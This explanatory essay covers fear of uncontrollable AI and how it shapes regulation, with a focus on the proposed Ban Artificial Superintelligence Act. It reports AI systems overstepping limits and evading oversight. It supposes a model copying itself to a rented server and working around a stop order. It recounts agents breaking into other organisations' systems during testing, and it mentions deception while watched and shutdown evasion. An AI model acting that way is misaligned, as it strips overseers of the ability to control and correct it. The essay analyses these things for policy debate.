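# Fear of Uncontrollable AI and How It Shapes Regulation

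## What people mean by uncontrollable AI, and what a law can aim at

Fear of uncontrollable AI is the worry that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they will be unable to stop it. The worry is older than the computer, but for most of its history it was confined to novelists, playwrights and a few mathematicians, and had no bearing on law. In 2023, two open letters brought it to the attention of governments, and legislators have since begun to write it into rules. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, contains duties for AI developers to assess and reduce the danger. So does the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which details developers' obligations under the EU's AI Act. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act to address the same concern.

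### Loss of control

The feared event is usually called loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Both conditions must hold, so the term does not cover a system that does something unwanted but stops when told, or one that nobody could stop but that has so far done what its owners want.

Official definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two of them. The EU's Code of Practice covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the first *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments, is stricter because the system must be outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". If an AI system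 copied itself to a rented server and its developer needed two days to find and delete the copy, those two days would seem to count as loss of control under the Code's wording. They probably would not under the report's wording, because the developer had a way to regain control.

One way to make room for both is to grade the cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scheme with two scales, severity (how many people a case affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A case low on both is a "deviation". A severe case is "bounded" loss of control if people can still end it, and "strict" loss of control if they cannot easily do so. The two-day copy would be a deviation if it did no damage and a bounded case if it had crippled a hospital network in the meantime. People who agree on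 the facts of such an episode can still disagree about whether AI got out of control, because some count deviations and others count only strict cases.

People also use the phrase for three different problems: misuse, ordinary malfunction, and society's general difficulty in steering the technology. A company that lets an AI system pay its bills could run into any of them.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. For example, a thief might break into the company's network and have the system send money to his account, in which case the system is still doing what a person wants. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the misuses already on record, but add that systematic data on how common these are remains limited.

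In an ordinary malfunction, the system might misread an invoice and pay ten times the amount due. A clerk notices, recovers the money and corrects the setting. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists invented facts, faulty computer code and misleading medical advice among everyday examples. These can do serious damage, but the system does not resist correction. It would be loss of control if the clerk ordered the payments to stop and the system found a way around the order and kept paying to finish its task.

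Society can struggle to steer AI even if no system disobeys. If every firm in an industry hands its payments, then its hiring, then its planning to AI because rivals have done so and the results seem good, after some years no manager can take the decisions back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* calls this "passive" loss of control, in contrast to the "active" kind, in which an AI system gets around or opposes human oversight. The definition at the start of this discussion fits the active kind. The passive kind is a real concern with its own literature, but neither an off switch nor a better-behaved model would fix it.

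The categories of AI risk overlap. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and put risks to human autonomy in a separate class of "systemic" risks. A hacker who releases an AI system he then cannot call back has both committed misuse and caused a loss of control. Anyone judging a real case, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, has to ask what the people in charge intended and whether they could have stopped it.

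### Where the idea came from

The word "robot" comes from a play about this fear, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, published in 1920 and in English in 1923. His robots are living workers made of artificial flesh. A factory on a remote island produces them by the hundred thousand, and a placard in its office advertises them as the cheapest labour. The catastrophe has two causes. First, the factory's chief physiologist, to please the general manager's wife, secretly alters the formula so that a few hundred robots become more like people, and these lead a revolt. Second, people already depend on robots for labour and have long used them as soldiers. Robots also far outnumber human beings by then, so the revolt succeeds easily. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

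Scientists took up the idea once computers existed. In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and said that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the passage. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained how this could happen.

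In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine without it rebelling. He first disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could already beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. Such machines also work so fast that people may understand what one is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator has to know in time that he should press it. Wiener retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

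A machine can also be given the wrong purpose. A bottle factory set to maximise output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learns to fight from war games may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, if the rules of the game do not match what the country really wants. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His two conditions, a wrong purpose and no chance to intervene, are close to the two halves of the modern definition.

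The third early statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. This matters for control because people would end up in charge of machines that no person had designed, and Good declined to guess on what principles the later ones would work. Yet his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Both those who want to stop the development of very powerful AI and those who want to speed it up can therefore draw on his paper.

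### The open letters of 2023

For half a century after Good, mostly specialists discussed the subject. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It has gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

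The letter combines several of the problems distinguished above. It asks whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether to automate all jobs away, whether to build minds that might replace people, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". It also describes the laboratories as caught in an out-of-control race. A reader could sign it because they worried about misuse, unemployment or disobedient machines.

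The second letter, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, was far shorter. Its 22 words rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It does not explain how AI might cause extinction, and it proposes no law. It made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Companies rarely claim that their own line of work might end the human race, and people have argued ever since about how to interpret the statement.

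Governments responded within the year. In November 2023 they met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, where they issued a declaration that named "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI, along with misuse and cybersecurity. They also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. It draws on more than a hundred experts and makes no policy recommendations, but its chair, Bengio, had signed the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute has meanwhile gone beyond calling for a pause. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

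### Three technical terms

A *model* is the trained core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify changes. GPT-4 was at the frontier when the pause letter singled it out, but later models have long since passed it. Legal texts use related terms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites "dual-use foundation models" in a 2023 US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, and warns that these phrases do not mean the same thing.

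An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. A chatbot writes out instructions for booking a flight, while an agent opens the airline's site, picks the seat and pays. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it act, so its powers depend on both. Agents raise Wiener's problem of speed in a new form, because the more steps a system takes unsupervised, the less chance a person has to intervene before a mistake does harm.

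*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, not the number performed per second. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25, and a computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to complete them.

Lawmakers care about training compute because it is easier to measure than capability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that more training compute has tended to go with more ability for a given type of model. When CSET wrote, the models that used the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a legal threshold at that level does not cover small developers.

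### The breed, the bite or the owner

Every law needs a trigger, the condition that brings someone or something under it. Lawmakers regulating AI have the same choice of triggers as a town council dealing with dangerous dogs. The council can require a muzzle on every dog of certain breeds, whether or not the dog has ever hurt anyone. It can leave all dogs alone until one injures somebody. Or it can put duties on anyone who keeps many dogs or trains them as guards.

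A *capability-based rule*, the counterpart of the breed law, applies to a model based on what it can do, or on a proxy for its capabilities such as the amount of computation used to train it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

An *output-based rule*, the counterpart of the bite law, applies to what AI produces, what people use it for, or the harm it causes. Examples include a ban on AI-made intimate images of real people and duties for employers who screen job applicants with AI.

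A *developer-based rule* applies to a company because of its size, spending or activities. For example, it might cover every firm that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research, whichever models it builds.

The literature often divides AI regulation into model-based, use-based and entity-based approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use these terms in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and favour the entity-based approach. They also separate the trigger of a law from the duties it imposes. For example, a law can apply to a company because of its spending and then require it to test each of its models. Lawmakers can also combine targets. The 2023 pause letter called for oversight of highly capable systems, which targets capability, and for liability for harm that AI causes, which targets outputs.

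Anyone writing such a law therefore faces two questions. The first is whether fear of losing control should shape the law at all when nobody can yet measure the danger well. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The second is whether the law should target the model, its outputs and uses, or the company behind it. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, someone who distrusts the fear may still want a law on the largest developers so that the public can find out what they are building. Someone who shares the fear may doubt that any count of arithmetic operations identifies the right models to regulate.

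## The case for acting before there is proof

People who want the law to act now against uncontrollable AI disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" on the current path. Both support the same bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Supporters of early action can disagree about the odds because their case rests on the belief that a government that waits for proof will get it too late.

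### The argument

The argument starts from the possibility that an AI disaster could be irreversible. Governments have made many technologies safer by trial and error. After an air crash, investigators look for the faulty part and regulators order airlines to replace it. This works because society survives the crash and can act on what it learns. If an AI system killed most of humanity, or permanently took over its institutions, nobody could correct the mistake.

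This reasoning applies only to the very worst cases. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who co-wrote the bill, has compared the event he fears to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the world survived Chernobyl and changed how it runs reactors. An AI accident on that scale would be a strong reason for strict safety rules, but people could still learn from it.

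Adherents also argue that there may be no proof until the harm occurs. A carmaker can crash a car with a dummy inside, but nobody can find out for certain whether people can control a superintelligence without building one, and if they can't, the test itself would cause the disaster. Tests on weaker systems may not be conclusive, because a system that can deceive people might behave well while its developers are watching.

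The bill's sponsors nevertheless rely on existing evidence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, they cite recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet during testing and broke into other organisations' systems. This weakens the claim that proof comes too late, because if survivable failures come first, lawmakers can learn from them in the usual way. The best reply is that small failures show how today's models misbehave but offer little evidence of whether anyone could contain a much more capable one. Warnings also help only if lawmakers act on them, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, complained in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* that Congress and the president had "essentially done nothing" despite a stream of such reports.

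Regulation would be unnecessary if AI companies stopped on their own, but adherents doubt that they will, even if their executives aren't reckless. Suppose two companies would both prefer to slow down together because they think it would be safer. Neither slows down, because each fears that if it does so alone, the other will take its customers and best researchers. A law that binds both at once removes that fear.

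Sanders's office supports this point with the companies' own promises. Several have said they would pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards, but his office told MeriTalk that none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". Stopping for a few weeks to fix a fault does not really answer that charge, because the harder test is whether a company would hold back for as long as the danger lasted while its rivals gained on it. Casar adds that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

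If all of this is right, governments have to act before there is proof, because only they can make every competitor comply. But the argument does not establish what they should do. They could send inspectors into laboratories or impose a total ban before any catastrophe, and choosing between the two requires a view on who has to prove what.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that a serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. It has a weak and a strong version, and people who invoke it often shift from one to the other.

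The best-known statement of the weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations environment conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Anyone who proposes a measure still has to show that it is worth its cost.

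The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity, who must show that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Most rich countries already regulate medicines this way, and a company cannot sell a new drug until it has given the regulator evidence of safety. But the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version, when applied generally, would forbid every course of action, including regulation, because every course carries some risk. For example, keeping a drug off the market can also kill patients.

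The argument for modest AI measures needs only the weak version of the precautionary principle. Safety tests, incident reports and outside inspections are a small burden compared with the harm in question, and uncertainty is a poor reason to delay them. A ban needs the strong version, limited to harms that are both global and irreversible so that it does not forbid everything. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* uses this strong version, because anyone who wants to build superintelligence would first have to win broad agreement from scientists and strong support from the public.

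Supporters argue that nobody can show that a superintelligence is controllable without first building one. If they are right, scientists may never reach the agreement required to lift the prohibition, and it could become permanent. Supporters could accept that result or explain what evidence short of a finished system would be enough.

### A ban, a pause or a slower pace

A ban on superintelligence is in one respect the mildest of the demands, because it concerns machines that do not yet exist. Someone can support the 2025 statement and still use, sell or improve today's models. Such a ban is still a new idea in American politics, where Sanders was the first prominent politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

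A pause applies to work already under way. The 2023 open letter asked for at least six months, but a fixed period can run out before anyone has learned anything. Later proposals tie the end of the pause to an event. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of new data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, calls this a "reasonable pause" in AI development.

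A law can also allow a pause only after an official finds a danger. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under this bill, development continues by default and the government must justify stopping it. Someone who thinks there will be no proof until the harm occurs would expect the suspension to come too late.

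Those who ask for a slower pace want development to continue under more supervision. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic cannot carry out the other two proposals alone. This is what one would expect from the race argument, since a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors but would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

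Amodei acknowledges the danger. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes him in the same month as saying that AI, if people manage it poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". People can share that fear and still reject a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he favoured "a more measured approach".

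### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Cerón Uribe and Scholz support combines a permanent ban with a pause. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

Under the bill, a system would count as artificial superintelligence if it met a threshold based on human performance or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors tightened the first test during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds"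 human performance across most domains.

The change in wording matters for systems near the threshold. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the first summary, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. A model that matched people in all areas could have fallen under the first wording. Under the later wording, it would have to surpass them or meet the test about disempowering humanity.

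The bill would also ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. The Hong Kong news site HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This ban could apply well before anyone builds a superintelligence. The incidents the sponsors cite involved models that broke into other organisations' computers, so some existing models may already have one of the listed traits. Much would depend on how strictly officials interpret words like "deceive".

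The pause has a separate trigger. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill generally treats a system as advanced if its developer used at least 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The head of the new department would adjust the number every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Fine-tuning gives a finished model further training to change its behaviour. Developers also use it to correct faults, so a pause this broad could stop them from making an existing model safer.

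The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or fill them quickly with people who would write lenient rules. The sponsors want a cabinet-level department with a board of scientific advisers. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and would need approval before releasing it to the public. Requiring permission first would put the strong version of precaution into practice. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable.

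Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could individuals who work outside any company. HK01 reports that employees who are not decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". It could also forfeit its assets and intellectual property. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

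Neither bill had left committee by the November 2026 election. The Los Angeles Times had described the proposal as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump opposes such controls and could veto a new bill. Even if every Democrat voted for it, they would fall short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

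### The cost of waiting

Cautious regulators have to consider the harms of delaying AI as well as those of rushing it. If advanced AI would speed up the search for new medicines, a pause means some people die of diseases it would have helped to cure, and those deaths are irreversible too. I. J. Good went further in 1965 and claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

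A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a year's delay would cause ten million deaths, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people on Earth. The delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. Scholz, who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, would readily accept a delay on those terms. Someone who puts the danger at one in 10,000 should reject it, even if it removed the danger entirely. So the size of the possible harm cannot settle the question by itself. Adherents also need at least a rough estimate of its likelihood, which nobody can yet measure well.

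The delay also has to reduce the danger. It may be very valuable if researchers spend the year learning how to control powerful systems, but if they learn nothing, it only postpones the same danger by a year. The Act's pause would allow time to set up a regulator, which is useful only if the regulator can then tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

Casar answers the objection that the bill would delay AI's benefits by arguing that it leaves most AI alone. He told Roll Call that it would not pause all systems, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". His argument holds if those breakthroughs come from specialised models trained with less than 10^25 operations, but the pause would delay them if they depend on the largest general-purpose models. The permanent ban is harder to defend against this objection, because as long as it stayed in force, people would go without any benefits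 that superintelligence might safely bring.

### If China does not stop

A national law binds only one country's companies. Critics of the bill fear that if American developers stop, Chinese developers will overtake them, and the world will get the same technology from a different government. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

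Supporters of early action argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. The argument for racing assumes that the winner can control what it builds, which is the point in dispute. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could pause briefly without losing it, though an open-ended pause would eventually use up any lead.

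Yet the reply about the prize also weakens the case for stopping alone. An uncontrollable system built in China would threaten Americans as much as one built in California. A national pause would hold back some of the leading developers and might buy time, but it could not prevent the catastrophe by itself. The sponsors seem to accept this, since their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to hinder its development abroad. Casar cites Cold War agreements as a model. He also acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home until there is an international agreement.

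The Cold War offers limited support for going first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the three signed a treaty banning most kinds of test in 1963. Each side could detect the others' large tests from a distance. A training run inside a data centre gives outsiders much less to detect, so an agreement on AI would probably depend on inspectors. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, has called for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would require both governments to let foreigners into some of their most closely guarded laboratories.

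## The case that fear makes bad law

People who want early action consider fear of uncontrollable AI reasonable because there may be no proof of the danger before it arrives. Their critics think lawmakers who act on that fear will write bad laws. These critics fall into two camps. Free-market writers, technology investors and some scholars of risk think the danger is exaggerated and expect excessive, costly rules. Many researchers who study the damage AI does today want governments to regulate it, but worry that lawmakers will focus on runaway machines and neglect biased hiring software and fake intimate images.

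### Probability neglect

The case against too much law owes a good deal to Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who criticised the strong precautionary principle. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that people feeling a strong emotion think about how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is.

His clearest evidence comes from an experiment on electric shocks. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine that they were due to take part in a study that might give them a short, painful but not dangerous shock. Other people imagined a study that might cost them $20. The researchers told some participants that the chance of the bad outcome was 1% and others that it was 99%, then asked how much they would pay to get out of the study. The median answers were:

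| Imagined outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People who faced a money loss paid far more to avoid an almost certain loss than an unlikely one, roughly as an economist would expect, while those who faced a shock hardly distinguished between the two. If escaping a nearly certain shock is worth $10, escaping a one-in-a-hundred chance of it should be worth about 10 cents, but they offered $7.

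Nobody in the experiment paid money or received a shock, so it shows what people say they would pay. In a follow-up, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer by 173%. When he added that the disease was gruesome and ate away at the internal organs, the same increase raised it by only 81%. He had predicted a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant. Later experiments gave stronger results. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, found that a tenfold change in a vividly described arsenic risk made no difference to what people would pay. People also demanded the same payment to accept a shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

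Reassurance may not help much either. Sunstein describes a study in which the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave people an alarming and a calming account of the same danger, one from industry and the other from government. People gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever source it came from. Other research found that people grow more worried when they discuss a danger, even if they mostly hear how unlikely it is.

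The right policy often depends on the odds, but someone picturing the end of the human race may demand the same ban whether the chance of it is one in 800 or one in 10,000. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments are also prone to this neglect of probability, because officials are human and respond to public pressure. In an earlier essay, *The Laws of Fear* (2001), Sunstein concluded that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people".

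That advice is hard to apply to uncontrollable AI because there are no statistics to follow. An essay in the Winter 2025 edition of the magazine New Humanist collects some estimates. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would kill or permanently disempower humanity within a century. Geoffrey Hinton says 10% within 30 years. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the danger below that of an asteroid strike. These are personal judgments, not figures based on past cases like an insurer's estimates for house fires.

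In a footnote, Sunstein distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Under uncertainty, he writes, people might do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Worrying about the worst case may therefore be reasonable when no one knows its probability, even though ignoring a known probability of one in a million is a mistake. So Sunstein's theory counts against fear of AI only to the extent that someone can show the odds of the worst case are low, and the experts who might show this disagree.

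Maximin does not justify every law that fear inspires, though, because a ban also has a worst case, such as a medicine that never gets invented. That loss is harder to picture than a rogue machine, and Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What?* that people who try to be cautious often guard against whichever danger comes most easily to mind.

### How a worry can feed on itself

Probability neglect happens in one person's head. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses another mental shortcut, the availability heuristic, to explain how a whole country can come to fear the wrong thing. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In an availability cascade, public talk about a danger supplies the examples, which make the danger seem more plausible and lead to more talk.

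The process usually begins with a striking event. Most people know little about the danger, so they rely on what others seem to believe. Each person who adopts the belief makes it look better supported to the next, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Once the belief seems widely accepted, a reputational cascade can follow, in which people who privately doubt it keep quiet or repeat it to avoid disapproval, so newcomers hear only one side. Activists, journalists, officials and companies can push the process along for their own purposes, and Kuran and Sunstein call people who do this "availability entrepreneurs". Politicians respond last, when opposing the belief has become politically risky.

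Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company had put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an old canal, and the local government later built over 200 houses around it. The canal overflowed in 1976, and newspapers reported residents' fears of burns, foul smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in some basements, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency said the levels were not threatening.

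In 1978, a resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests. The local health department cited studies that showed no signs of leukaemia, but it gave residents figures without explaining them. When the state's health commissioner proposed moving only pregnant women and infants, the other residents took this as proof that they were in danger too. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Studies of illness in the area alarmed Congress in 1979, and people who questioned them risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Other researchers discredited those studies two years later. In May 1980, after another flawed study reached the front page of the *New York Times*, residents held two federal officials hostage, and President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families the next day.

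The same year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which pays for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Kuran and Sunstein report that later health studies found no abnormal trends among Love Canal residents, and they say nobody ever proved that the contamination posed a significant risk. But the Environmental Protection Agency had begun drafting a law on waste dumps before the panic. Love Canal was also only one of many sites, so the money may have done some good elsewhere even if the residents of Love Canal were never in much danger.

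Several features of the AI debate fit this pattern. The 2023 extinction statement persuaded people largely through its list of signatories. If many of them signed because Hinton and Bengio had, hundreds of names may represent only a few independent judgments. The sponsors of the ban on superintelligence build their case on vivid recent events, as Gibbs did. But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so these similarities do not show whether the fear is justified. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, later medical evidence discredited the Love Canal scare. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and the dispute is over what the break-in means.

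Some of the theory's admirers have a stake in AI regulation. The technology investor Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years, under a quotation about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein did not intend the theory to serve one side. Their examples of availability entrepreneurs include people working for corporations, who publicise huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Someone who repeats that any AI law will hand the future to China may be running the same kind of campaign.

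They proposed to protect officials from sudden swings in opinion without deciding in advance whether there should be more regulation or less. Their suggestions include independent peer review, a public database on risks and a requirement to compare costs and benefits. Peer review of claims about AI incidents would be simple to adopt. Comparing costs and benefits is much harder because it requires knowing the probability of harm, which nobody does.

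### Technopanic

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They use "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They argue that extreme language leads policymakers to adopt strict rules, which then stop useful inventions.

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors give the example of a conversation in early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a *New York Times* columnist's marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a company would normally fix a fault like this and apologise to the customer, but the story became one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. Within a few months, the idea that AI could kill everyone had moved from British tabloids to the cover of *Time*. They also quote the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which says that news outlets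 compete during a panic to publish the most outlandish claims.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list several signs of technopanic, including religious language about the end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping control of research without regard for its drawbacks. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. The list fairly describes how some people write about AI, but it identifies their tone, and a shrill writer can still be correct. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues concede that AI can "pose real threats" and that many of its critics argue calmly.

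The more practical worry about laws produced by panic is that, as New Humanist puts it, "panics fade, but laws linger." The magazine gives the example of a 2024 report that proposed international monitoring of the computing power used to train advanced models. Its writers warned that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties" and entrench authoritarian governments. The magazine does not oppose all regulation, but argues that AI laws should be proportionate, open to challenge and reversible. It faults the EU's AI Act for requiring periodic reviews but not an expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

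The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does badly by that standard because neither its ban nor its pause has an end date. An expiry date would address part of the objection, since Congress would have to renew the ban or let it lapse. People who think superintelligence would kill everyone might reply that, with an expiry date, companies would only learn how long they have to wait.

### AI as a normal technology

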